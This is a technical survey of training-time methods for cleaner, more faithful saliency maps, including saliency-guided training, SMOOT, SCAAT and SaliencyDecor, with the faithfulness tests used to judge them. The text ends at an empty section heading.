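# Training Models for Sparser and More Faithful Saliency Maps without Human Annotation

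## Feature attributions, and what it means for one to be faithful

A feature attribution, or saliency map, gives each input feature of a machine-learning model a score that should reflect how much the feature mattered to one prediction. For an image classifier, the features are pixels, and people usually view the attribution as a heat map laid over the picture. Developers use these maps to debug models, and a doctor might use one to see which part of a scan led to the model's diagnosis. Maps from ordinarily trained networks tend to look grainy. Since about 2017, researchers have tried to get cleaner maps by changing how they train the network rather than how they compute the map. Some of these methods need people to mark which features are relevant or irrelevant, while annotation-free methods use class labels at most.

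Training of this kind may make a saliency map cleaner without improving the explanation. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026), Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues trained a brain tumour classifier on 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, once in the ordinary way and once with a penalty that grows when the map fails to move with the image under flips and crops. With the penalty, the share of the map's total score that fell inside the tumour outline rose from 11.17% to 18.01%. But on three tests of whether the highlighted pixels drove the prediction, the map did better on one, worse on another and the same on the third.

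### Four attribution methods

The simplest attribution is the input gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivate it with a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight is the obvious measure of its importance. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives

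$$g_i(x) = \frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

where $f_c$ is the model's score for class $c$ and $x_i$ is the $i$-th feature. Intuitively, pixels with a large gradient are the ones that need the smallest change to move the score the most. For a map, one normally takes absolute values. The computation needs a single backward pass through the network and no annotation beyond the class labels.

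A gradient is purely local, though, so it can understate a feature's importance where the function has flattened out, a problem called saturation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$. Moving $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by about 0.993, but the slope at $x = 1$ is only 0.034, so the gradient makes the model's only feature look almost irrelevant.

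Integrated gradients deals with saturation by accumulating the slope along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, to the actual input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define it as

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 g_i\big(z(\alpha)\big)\, d\alpha, \qquad z(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,x' + \alpha\,x,$$

where $g_i$ is the input gradient from above and the point $z(\alpha)$ travels from the baseline to the input as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. The intuition is that each feature collects the credit it earns on the way from "nothing there" to the real input. The scores add up exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness, and in the example above the feature duly gets 0.993. The method costs 20 to 300 gradient evaluations per input. It also depends on the baseline: against a black one, a black pixel always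 scores zero, because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero.

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, replaced the single baseline with random draws from the training data $D$. Their expected gradients are

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\right],$$

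which compares the input with typical examples instead of an artificial blank. Writing the attribution as an expectation makes it cheap enough to use inside training. One random baseline and one random point on the line per example suffice, since the sampling error averages out over many steps.

Grad-CAM works at a different level of the network. The last convolutional layer of an image classifier produces a set of feature maps $A^k$, coarse grids that record where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weight each grid by the average gradient of the class score over its $Z$ positions, add the grids up and discard negative values:

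$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

The result shows where the patterns that support the class occur. The grid has only 14 × 14 cells for VGG-16, a widely used image network, so a Grad-CAM map looks smooth regardless of how the network uses individual pixels.

### Why raw gradients look noisy

In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) considered two explanations for the grain. The scattered pixels that the map highlights may really be central to how the network classifies the picture, or the derivative may fluctuate so sharply over tiny distances that its value at any one point means little. As evidence for the second explanation, they followed one pixel's derivatives along a short line of images, from a photograph to a slightly noisy copy that looks the same to a person. The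 derivatives swung widely, even though the network classified every image on the line correctly. To reduce the grain, Smilkov and colleagues averaged the gradients of about 50 noisy copies. They also found that adding noise to the images during training made the maps cleaner, without changing how the maps were computed.

Later work has examined the ReLU, the activation function $\max(0, z)$, which has a kink at zero. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, proposed that noise appears when irrelevant features pass through ReLU units. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, tested the ReLU's effect more directly by training otherwise identical networks with the kink smoothed to different degrees, on three image datasets and with ten random seeds. On average, the closer the activation came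 to a true ReLU, the more fine-grained detail the input gradient contained. They argue that this grain reflects the network's real reliance on fine detail, and that a map smoothed after training describes a smoother function than the one the network computes.

Some of the noise in gradient-based saliency maps may come from the gradient itself. Differentiation amplifies rapid variation in any function, and Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, trace a pervasive bias in these maps to the use of the gradient. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still treats it as uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of the model or comes from the attribution method. This matters for methods that clean maps through training, because if the noise comes from the model, training can remove it only by producing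 a different model. The cleaner map may then accurately describe that new model rather than the original.

### Putting the attribution into the loss

Most of the training schemes fit one template, which Erion and colleagues write as

$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}(\theta; X, y) + \lambda\,\Omega(\Phi(\theta, X)).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the task loss for a model with parameters $\theta$ on inputs $X$ with labels $y$, $\Phi$ is the matrix of attributions, $\Omega$ is a penalty on them, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the task loss. The penalty can be any differentiable function. Since $\Phi$ usually contains a derivative of the model, each update has to differentiate through that derivative, which slows training.

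The early version of this idea relied on human masks. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, had annotators supply a matrix $A$ with $A_{nd} = 1$ wherever feature $d$ ought to be irrelevant to example $n$, and penalized the gradient there:

$$\Omega = \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2,$$

with $\hat{y}_{nk}$ the predicted probability of class $k$. They chose to shrink irrelevant gradients rather than enlarge relevant ones, because even a relevant feature can properly have a small gradient far from the decision boundary. One of their tests, Decoy MNIST, adds a grey square to a corner of each handwritten digit. In the training set the shade of the square gives the digit away; in the test set it is random. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% in testing. Penalizing the gradient on the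 squares overcame the problem.

Their premise was that if an explanation faithfully describes a model's behaviour, constraining the explanation will constrain the behaviour. Annotation-free schemes rely on the same premise, but they have no annotations marking which features are irrelevant, so they replace the mask with a general assumption. These schemes fall into three main families.

- **Masking** assumes that a low gradient signals irrelevance. In the saliency-guided training of Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, the lowest-gradient features of an input $X$ give way to random values, which produces a masked input $\tilde{X}$, and the loss gains a term $\lambda D_{KL}(f(X)\,\|\,f(\tilde{X}))$ that measures how far the two predictions differ. This fits the template only loosely. The gradient selects what to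 mask, while the penalty falls on the outputs.
- **Sparsity** penalties assume that few features should matter. Erion and colleagues reward a high Gini index of the mean absolute attributions $a_1, \dots, a_p$, where $G(a) = \sum_{i,j}|a_i - a_j| \,/\, (2p\sum_i a_i)$. The index is 0 when all $p$ scores are equal and close to 1 when a single feature holds everything.
- **Consistency** penalties assume that relevance should travel with the image. For a transformation $T$, such as a flip, they compare the transformed map $T(\Phi(x))$ with the map of the transformed image, $\Phi(T(x))$. The penalty in the brain-scan experiment, Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency, is of this kind.

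### Five properties of a map

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausible if it convinces people. Nobody can observe a reasoning process directly, so work on saliency maps generally uses a narrower definition, under which an attribution is faithful if it agrees with what changes the model's output. The table compares faithfulness in this sense with the properties that people most often confuse with it.

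| Property | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Agreement with what changes the model's output | Blanking the top-scoring pixels makes the prediction collapse |
| Plausibility | Agreement with what a person would mark as relevant | A radiologist looks at the map and finds it sensible |
| Localization | Share of the attribution inside an annotated object or lesion | 18% of the score lies within the tumour outline |
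| Sparsity | Concentration of the attribution on few features | A handful of pixels hold nearly all the score |
| Consistency | Agreement between the map of a transformed image and the transformed map | Flipping the scan flips the map |

In Decoy MNIST, a map can have some of these properties and lack others. If a network relies on the grey square, a map that puts its whole score on that square is sparse and faithful, and the score would move with the square if the image were mirrored. The map is also implausible, and its localization on the digit is zero. A map that traced the digit would look plausible to people but would be unfaithful, because the network relies on the square instead.

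Milder versions of this occur in real data. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a photograph of a cabbage butterfly where the attribution also highlights the leaf. The leaf may well contribute to the prediction, so score outside the butterfly need not be an error. Akter and colleagues note that earlier work on the brain-scan dataset had shown that a model can predict the tumour type from parts of the image outside the tumour. Moving a map's score into the tumour outline therefore does not necessarily bring the map closer to what the classifier uses.

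Jacovi and Goldberg argue from the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness. If people already knew how the model reached its prediction, they would not need the explanation, so they can only assess whether it is plausible. In their worst case, a judge reads a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, and mistakes it for the actual basis of the prediction. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies the model and a determined critic will always find a counterexample.

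### The tests

Localization has the simplest measures. The pointing game counts how often the highest-scoring pixel falls inside the annotated region $R$. Relevance mass accuracy is the fraction of the total score that falls inside $R$, $\sum_{i \in R} a_i / \sum_i a_i$. Higher is better for both.

For faithfulness there is no reference answer, only proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes their validation as an open problem. The most common proxies for images are the deletion and insertion tests, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced in *RISE*. Let $x_{-q}$ be the input after removal of the top-scoring fraction $q$ of its pixels, and let $x_{+q}$ be an empty or blurred image after restoration of that same fraction. With $p_c$ the probability of the class,

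$$\mathrm{Deletion} = \int_0^1 p_c(x_{-q})\,dq, \qquad \mathrm{Insertion} = \int_0^1 p_c(x_{+q})\,dq.$$

The deletion and insertion scores are both areas under a curve (AUC). If the top pixels matter, removing them makes the probability fall fast and restoring them makes it rise fast, so a low deletion score and a high insertion score are good. In the brain-scan experiment, Akter and colleagues found that the consistency penalty improved insertion from 0.73 to 0.78 but worsened deletion from 0.36 to 0.41. A third score, which removes whole regions instead of pixels, was 0.57 for both models. Comparing two different models can itself distort these scores.

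Work on text uses a similar pair. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) built *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets with human-marked evidence, and they scored agreement with that evidence separately from faithfulness. If $r$ is the set of words that the attribution ranks highest, and $f_j$ the model's output for class $j$, then

$$\mathrm{Comprehensiveness} = f_j(x) - f_j(x \setminus r), \qquad \mathrm{Sufficiency} = f_j(x) - f_j(r).$$

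High comprehensiveness is good because it means the prediction gets worse without those words. Low sufficiency is good because it means those words alone nearly reproduce the prediction. Ismail and colleagues average both over several sizes of $r$, from 1% to 50% of the words.

All four scores show the model inputs with holes in them, unlike anything it met in training, and the output may drop for that reason alone. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore proposed to remove and retrain (ROAR). They remove the top-scoring fraction $t$ of features from every example, train a fresh model on what is left, and measure its test accuracy, repeating the training five times for each setting. Random removal serves as the comparison:

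$$\mathrm{ROAR}(t) = \mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{random}}(t) - \mathrm{Acc}_{\Phi}(t).$$

A large positive gap is good because it means the attribution identified information that a new model needed. If accuracy does not drop, either the removed features were uninformative or other features carried the same information.

Randomization tests ask for less. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, start from the observation that for a linear model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ the gradient is simply $(w_1, w_2)$, so new weights mean a new explanation. Their weight randomization test re-initializes a trained network's weights, either cumulatively through the layers or one layer at a time, and compares the maps before and after. Label randomization compares the map of a normally trained model with that of a model trained on shuffled labels. In both cases the quantity of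 interest is

$$\mathrm{sim}\big(\Phi(f_\theta, x),\ \Phi(f_{\tilde\theta}, x)\big),$$

where $\tilde\theta$ are the randomized weights or the weights learned from shuffled labels. Low similarity is good. For $\mathrm{sim}$ they used rank correlation, an index of structural similarity between images, and the correlation of histograms of gradients, as *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) recounts. A pass is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, since a map can depend on the weights and still misrank the features. Even so, some popular methods fail: guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the backward pass and produces strikingly crisp pictures, gives much the same map for a network with random weights.

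## Training on inputs whose low-gradient features are masked

Ordinary training does not penalize a network for slight sensitivity to every background pixel, and that sensitivity can appear as noise in the saliency map. Saliency-guided training, the masking scheme of Ismail and colleagues, is meant to remove this noise. If the network learns to make the same prediction when its lowest-gradient input features are masked, the gradients of those features should fall towards zero and the other features should stand out.

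### The algorithm

Let $k$ be the number of features to mask, $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty and $\tau$ the learning rate. Each training step takes a small batch of inputs $X$ with labels $y$ and does the following.

1. Compute the input gradient $\nabla_X f_\theta(X)$.
2. Sort the features by gradient, which gives an ordering $I$.
3. Overwrite the bottom $k$ features to get a masked input $\tilde{X} = M_k(X, I)$.
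4. Run the network on both $X$ and $\tilde{X}$, and compute the loss
$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(X), y) + \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(f_\theta(X)\,\|\,f_\theta(\tilde{X})\big).$$
5. Update the weights: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}$.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in step 4 is $\sum_j f_j(X)\log\frac{f_j(X)}{f_j(\tilde{X})}$, summed over the classes. It is zero when the two predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. Each training iteration recomputes the gradient, so a feature masked in one iteration may be kept in a later one.

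Saliency-guided training avoids the second derivative that slows down training with gradient penalties. It uses the gradient only to rank features for masking. A tiny change in the weights doesn't change this ranking unless features are exactly tied, so the training code can treat the mask as a constant. Each step still needs an extra backward pass to find the input gradient, plus a forward and backward pass for the masked copy. Ismail and colleagues report that the method took about three times as long as ordinary training on the CIFAR-10 image dataset. It needed 124 passes through the data, against 118 for ordinary training, so almost all of the extra time comes from slower steps.

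The features and their replacements depend on the type of data. In images, Ismail and colleagues masked half of all features (392 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit) and replaced each with a random value from the colour channel's range. A random number has no meaning in place of a word, so in text they masked 60% to 80% of the words and replaced each with the last high-gradient word before it. This worked better than four alternatives, such as deleting the word or drawing a random one. In a time series, a feature is one reading at one time step, and the best share to mask ranged from 2% to 90% depending on the network and the dataset.

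The 90% figure is odd if the aim is to mask only irrelevant features. It comes from a synthetic dataset in which 900 of the 2,500 readings carry information about the class. Masking 90% leaves 250 readings, so at least 650 informative ones are masked too. The network can presumably classify inputs without them because the informative readings all carry the same signal, in which case masking removes redundant information as well as noise.

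The published algorithm also leaves some doubt about what "lowest" means. In its notation, step 2 sorts the raw gradients, sign included, but the argument for the method concerns gradients close to zero. A signed sort puts the most negative gradients at the bottom, though these belong to the features that lower the class score most when increased, and the near-zero gradients fall somewhere in the middle. If half the gradients are negative and $k$ is 50%, a signed sort masks every feature with a negative gradient, including the most influential ones, and keeps all the others, even those with gradients close to zero.

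Li, Qiang and colleagues (2022), in *Saliency Guided Adversarial Training for Learning Generalizable Features*, deliberately ranked gradients by signed value. They reasoned that strongly negative regions may be other objects in the background that mislead the model, so masking them helps it concentrate on the foreground. This aim is reasonable for the chest X-ray classifier they trained, but it differs from removing noise. A network that learns to ignore evidence against a class loses information that a faithful map should show.

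### A worked example

Take a logistic model with two features, $p = \sigma(z)$ with $z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Let the weights be $(2, 0.3)$ and the input $(1, 1)$. The gradient of the score $z$ is just the pair of weights, so the algorithm masks $x_2$, and signed and absolute sorting agree on this. Suppose the replacement value is $-1$. The score falls from 2.3 to 1.7 and the probability from 0.909 to 0.846. With one more decimal place, the penalty is

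$$D_{KL} = 0.9089\ln\frac{0.9089}{0.8455} + 0.0911\ln\frac{0.0911}{0.1545} \approx 0.018.$$

Write $\tilde{x}$, $\tilde{z}$ and $\tilde{p}$ for the masked input, its score and its probability. The derivative of the penalty with respect to each weight is

$$\frac{\partial D_{KL}}{\partial w_i} = p(1-p)(z-\tilde{z})\,x_i + (\tilde{p}-p)\,\tilde{x}_i,$$

which comes to about $-0.014$ for $w_1$ and $+0.113$ for $w_2$. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so the penalty shrinks $w_2$ and raises $w_1$ by about an eighth as much.

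The task loss also affects the weights. If the correct label is the positive class, its derivative is $p - 1 = -0.091$ for both weights, so ordinary training would raise both. With $\lambda = 1$ the total derivatives are $-0.105$ and $+0.022$, so $w_2$ still shrinks, but only slightly. With $\lambda$ below about 0.8 it would grow. The method therefore does not always suppress a low-gradient feature that helps with the task.

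For small changes in the score, the penalty has a simpler form. With $r_i$ the replacement value of feature $i$,

$$D_{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\Big(\sum_{i\ \text{masked}} w_i\,(x_i - r_i)\Big)^2.$$

This is a squared penalty on the weights of the masked features. It pushes those weights toward zero less strongly as they shrink, so it makes small gradients smaller without setting them to exactly zero. $w_1$ rises because of the factor $p(1-p)$. A larger $w_1$ makes the model more confident, and a confident model's probability changes less when the score changes.

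### Low gradients and irrelevant features

The method assumes that the network doesn't need features with low gradients. This assumption fails under saturation. For example, adding a weak second feature to the flattened-out function from the discussion of gradients gives $f(x) = (1 - e^{-5x_1}) + 0.1x_2$. At $(1, 1)$, the gradients are 0.034 for $x_1$ and 0.1 for $x_2$, yet $x_1$ contributes 0.993 of the total output of 1.093. The algorithm would mask $x_1$ and penalize the network for depending on its most useful input. If this penalty outweighs the task loss, the network stops using $x_1$. A map that ranks $x_1$ low then becomes correct, but only because training has discarded a good feature.

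High gradients are also an imperfect guide to which features are relevant. Karkehabadi, Homayoun and Sasan, in *SMOOT* (2024), tested a small CIFAR-10 network by masking pixels in test images from the highest gradient downward. They expected the network to do steadily worse, but for 16% of the images it did better at first and deteriorated only later, so some of the highest-ranked pixels had been hurting the prediction. A faithful map should mark these pixels because they affect the output, but they are not the relevant features that the method is meant to preserve.

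The initial weights are random, so the first masks are arbitrary, but this is probably a less serious problem than it looks. Suppose the logistic model begins with weights $(0.01, 0.02)$ and only $x_1$ carries information. The algorithm masks $x_1$, which has the smaller gradient, but the weights are so small that this hardly changes the prediction. If the replacement is again $-1$, the penalty pushes $w_1$ down with a derivative of about 0.01, while the task loss pushes it up with one of about 0.49. As a result, $x_1$ soon has the larger gradient, and the algorithm stops masking it.

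A deep network might not recover so easily from arbitrary early masks, but one of Ismail and colleagues' experiments suggests that these masks do little harm. They trained an MNIST network without masking and then fine-tuned it with masking, so the gradients were already informative when masking began. On their test of map quality, the fine-tuned network did better than an ordinary network but worse than one trained with masks from the start.

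### From indifference to small gradients

The method also assumes that if masking features barely changes a network's prediction, the gradients on those features are small. The gradient is zero if the output is constant over a feature's whole range, but training only makes the output roughly constant, and a roughly constant function can be steep. Suppose a network's score contains the term $0.01\sin(1000\,x_i)$. Replacing $x_i$ changes this term by at most 0.02, so the term barely affects the penalty. But its slope reaches 10, five times the larger weight in the worked example, so $x_i$ could rank highest in the saliency map. The sharp swings that Smilkov and colleagues found between almost identical images suggest that real networks contain similar ripples.

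A model can also lower the penalty by becoming more confident. In the logistic model, raising $w_1$ from 2 to 5 while leaving $w_2$ at 0.3 reduces the divergence from 0.018 to 0.001, but the gradient of the score with respect to the masked feature, $x_2$, does not change. The map gets cleaner only in relative terms, because the first feature now dominates it.

The method concentrates the maps slightly. In *SCAAT*, which proposes a rival scheme, Xu, Qin and colleagues (2023) measured the entropy of the input-gradient map. Entropy is lower when fewer pixels hold the score. Saliency-guided training lowered it from 5.89 to 5.60 on CIFAR-10 and from 5.49 to 5.21 on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. SCAAT reached 4.69 on CIFAR-10 and 4.45 on ImageNet.

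### What the experiments found

On images, Ismail and colleagues ran a version of the deletion test that tracks accuracy over the whole test set instead of the probability of the class. On MNIST the area under the curve, where lower is again better, was 3,360 for ordinary training, 1,818 for guided training from scratch and 2,259 for fine-tuning. This is a large improvement, although a network trained on half-overwritten images may also react differently to missing pixels, whichever ones are removed. Accuracy changed little, falling from 99.4% to 99.3% on MNIST and from 92.0% to 91.5% on CIFAR-10, and rising from 96.6% to 96.9% on photographs of 260 bird species.

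The gains on text were smaller. Ismail and colleagues tested the method on three ERASER datasets, using a recurrent network that reads each text in both directions. On Movie Reviews, where the model classifies reviews as favourable or unfavourable, comprehensiveness (how much the prediction drops when the top-ranked words are removed) rose from 0.200 to 0.240.

The results for sufficiency were worse. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and e-SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, random rankings scored better than the gradient rankings of either model. This means that keeping only a few words picked at random preserved the prediction better than keeping the words with the highest gradients. The short texts in e-SNLI may explain part of this. They average 16 words, so the 1% and 5% settings, which are included in the average score, amount to less than one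 word. FEVER texts average 327 words, so short texts don't explain the result there. The problem lies in the gradient ranking, and guided training did not fix it.

Ismail and colleagues built the data for the time-series experiments, so in these, unlike the others, they knew which readings were informative. They made ten synthetic datasets in which each example has 50 features at 50 time steps. In a patch of each example, they added 1 to the readings if the example belonged to one class and subtracted 1 if it belonged to the other. They then scored each attribution on precision (how many of the top-ranked readings were informative) and recall (how many informative readings ranked near the top), relative to a random ranking. The table gives the input gradient's scores averaged over the ten datasets, where zero means no better than chance.

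| Network | Precision, ordinary → guided | Recall, ordinary → guided |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, a recurrent network | −0.11 → −0.12 | −0.02 → 0.02 |
| LSTM with attention to earlier inputs | 0.06 → 0.12 | 0.07 → 0.14 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 0.11 → 0.17 | 0.13 → 0.17 |
| Transformer | −0.05 → −0.06 | 0.10 → 0.10 |

Guided training helped the two networks whose gradients already gave some indication of which readings were relevant. It did little for the plain LSTM, whose gradient ranked the readings less precisely than chance. This makes sense because the method uses the same gradient to choose what to mask, so it masks relevant readings when their gradients are low.

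For transformers, the other attribution methods fared worse still. Across the six methods that Ismail and colleagues tried, including integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, guided training lowered the transformer's average precision for five and its average recall for four. Ismail and colleagues describe the recall as improved, which is true on some of the datasets but not of the averages. Accuracy does not reflect these changes, since it was 99% or 100% for every network on every dataset. Precision and recall do not measure faithfulness directly, because a network can classify well from a fraction of the informative readings, and a faithful map would then omit the rest.

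### Choosing the mask for each image

Later schemes keep the comparison of two predictions and change the way they disturb the input. In SMOOT, Karkehabadi and colleagues drop the fixed $k$. Every training image starts with half its pixels masked, and after each pass the algorithm compares the network's softmax outputs (its class probabilities) on the masked and the original image:

$$\delta = \alpha\,\delta_1 + (1-\alpha)\,\delta_2, \qquad K \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(K + \lfloor\mu\delta\rfloor,\ 20\%,\ 80\%\big).$$

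Here $\delta_1$ is the change in the highest probability, $\delta_2$ is the average change in the next four, and $\alpha$ is a weight that favours $\delta_1$. The constant $\mu$ sets how fast the masked share $K$ changes. If masking makes the network more confident, the algorithm masks more of that image next time, and if confidence drops, it masks less. This per-image adjustment suits images with different amounts of background. It also rewards confidence even when the top class is wrong, because $\delta_1$ does not depend on the label.

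On MNIST, the number of masked pixels per image ranged from 234 to 544, with a median of 388, close to the fixed 392. The area under the masking curve was 36.35 for ordinary training, 34.67 for guided training and 33.16 for SMOOT. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing, the areas were 40.79, 39.91 and 36.18. SMOOT was also more accurate than guided training in every comparison, for instance 79.65% against 78.10% on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes. For the photographic datasets, though, the evidence on the maps consists of example pictures and plots of how widely the gradients spread. A wide spread means that some gradients are much larger than others, but it doesn't show whether the large ones are in the right place.

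HLGM, another 2024 scheme from the same group, masks both high and low gradients. *SaliencyDecor* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and colleagues, 2026), a paper by HLGM's developers, credits it with gains in accuracy and saliency quality but says it leaves correlations between the network's internal features in place.

### Perturbing instead of masking

Xu and colleagues' SCAAT replaces random overwriting with an adversarial attack. It averages the absolute gradient over small regions and selects the lowest-scoring share $q$ of the image. It then searches within that share for the perturbation $\delta$ that changes the prediction most, without changing any pixel by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$. The loss penalizes the difference between the predictions on $X$ and $X + \delta$, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence. SCAAT adapts $q$ to each image,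 increasing it while the network classifies the perturbed image correctly and decreasing it when the attack succeeds.

This closes much of the gap between indifference and small gradients. For small $\varepsilon$, the worst change that the attack can cause in the class score is

$$\max_{\delta}\,|\Delta f_c| \approx \varepsilon \sum_{i\ \in\ \text{lowest}} |g_i|,$$

where $g_i$ is the input gradient. A network can resist the attack only if the low gradients really are small, or if it is so confident that the change in score does not matter. A ripple that random replacement would miss is exactly what the search looks for. On ImageNet the Gini index of the maps rose from 0.455 to 0.601, at 2.5 times the ordinary training time. A cheaper one-step attack reached 0.578 at 1.4 times.

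To measure faithfulness, Xu and colleagues replaced up to 20% of each image's regions with random pixels, once starting with the most relevant region and once with the least relevant. They recorded the average drop in the prediction score each time and used the ratio of the first drop to the second as their main measure. For the input gradient on CIFAR-10, the ratio was 2.18 with ordinary training, 17.1 with guided training and 960 with SCAAT. These increases are large, but the ratio can also rise because the second drop shrinks toward zero. Multiplying the ratio by the second drop gives the first drop.

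| Dataset and training | Drop, most relevant regions | Drop, least relevant regions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.48 | 0.220 | 2.18 |
| CIFAR-10, guided | 0.25 | 0.015 | 17.1 |
| CIFAR-10, SCAAT | 0.17 | 0.0002 | 960 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 0.33 | 0.085 | 3.84 |
| ImageNet, guided | 0.22 | 0.042 | 5.13 |
| ImageNet, SCAAT | 0.31 | 0.001 | 321 |
| Tissue images, ordinary | 0.25 | 0.003 | 78.1 |
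| Tissue images, guided | 0.24 | 0.006 | 38.4 |
| Tissue images, SCAAT | 0.24 | 0.0002 | 1030 |

On all three datasets, removing the regions that the map ranks highest does less damage after guided training or SCAAT than after ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, the damage falls by about half with guided training and by almost two thirds with SCAAT. By the logic of the deletion test, this is worse. The huge ratios come entirely from the other end of the ranking, where the networks now barely respond to low-scoring regions. SCAAT's loss directly rewards this, so the result confirms that the training worked, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the top of the map is in the right order.

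In the same comparison, guided training did worse than its developers had reported. On the tissue images, which show slices of lymph nodes, it halved the ratio. On ImageNet, it cut the accuracy of ResNet-18, a standard image network, from 68.7% to 65.3%, while SCAAT kept 68.2%. Competitors ran these baselines and had less reason to tune them well, so the method's true losses may be smaller.

### Removing correlations inside the network

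SaliencyDecor, from April 2026, blames noisy maps on redundancy inside the network. If many internal features carry the same information, Karkehabadi and colleagues argue, the gradient spreads over all of them and the map blurs. They therefore whiten the internal features during training: a linear transformation removes the correlations within groups of 64 features and gives each feature the same variance. The loss becomes

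$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \alpha\,D_{KL}\big(f_\theta(X)\,\|\,f_\theta(\tilde{X})\big) + \lambda\,\big\|\tilde{Z}^{\top}\tilde{Z} - I\big\|_F,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $\tilde{Z}$ are the whitened features, $I$ is here the identity matrix, and the last term measures how far the features are from being uncorrelated. The masking uses absolute gradients and covers 25% of the pixels, and the KL term has a weight of only 0.1, against 1 in the original method.

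On MNIST, the area under the masking curve was 5,353 for ordinary training, 4,459 for guided training and 3,707 for SaliencyDecor. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 reached an accuracy of 94.59% with ordinary training, 92.77% with guided training and 95.12% with SaliencyDecor, which more than recovered the accuracy lost with guided training. Whitening alone does not explain this improvement, because a network with a standard whitening layer and no masking reached only 81.40%. The smaller mask does not explain it either, because SaliencyDecor still reached 94.75% with half the pixels masked. The lighter KL weight might contribute.

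These comparisons concern accuracy, however. Karkehabadi and colleagues did not run the masking test on a network with whitening alone, so their results cannot separate the effect of whitening on the maps from the effect of masking. The argument about blurred gradients is therefore plausible but has not been tested directly.

The evidence of faithfulness is narrow for all three later schemes. It includes no insertion tests, remove-and-retrain comparisons or randomization tests.

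| Scheme | Change to guided training | Faithfulness test | Where the test is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMOOT | Masked share adapts to each image | Accuracy as top pixels disappear | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 |
| SCAAT | Worst-case perturbation of low-gradient regions | Ratio of score drops | None of its three datasets |
| SaliencyDecor | Uncorrelated internal features | Accuracy as top pixels disappear | Every dataset except MNIST |

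MNIST is the only dataset that three of these experiments share, and their results differ on how much the original method helps. Guided training reduced the area under the masking curve by 46% in Ismail and colleagues' own experiment, by 17% in the SaliencyDecor comparison and by 5% in the SMOOT comparison. The papers use different units and may also use different ranges of masking, which would affect even the percentages. Yet the SMOOT experiment was meant to replicate the original, with the same kind of small network, 392 masked pixels and a $\lambda$ of 1. Guided training seems to reduce the area reliably on MNIST, but by an uncertain amount.

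## Penalties that make attributions sparse

Saliency-guided training makes saliency maps sparser indirectly, by penalizing changes in the prediction when low-gradient features are masked. A sparsity penalty acts directly on the attribution scores by adding a loss term that decreases as the attribution concentrates on fewer features. This requires a measure of concentration but no masked inputs. The two common measures, the L1 norm and the Gini index, affect the network differently.

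### The L1 norm of input gradients

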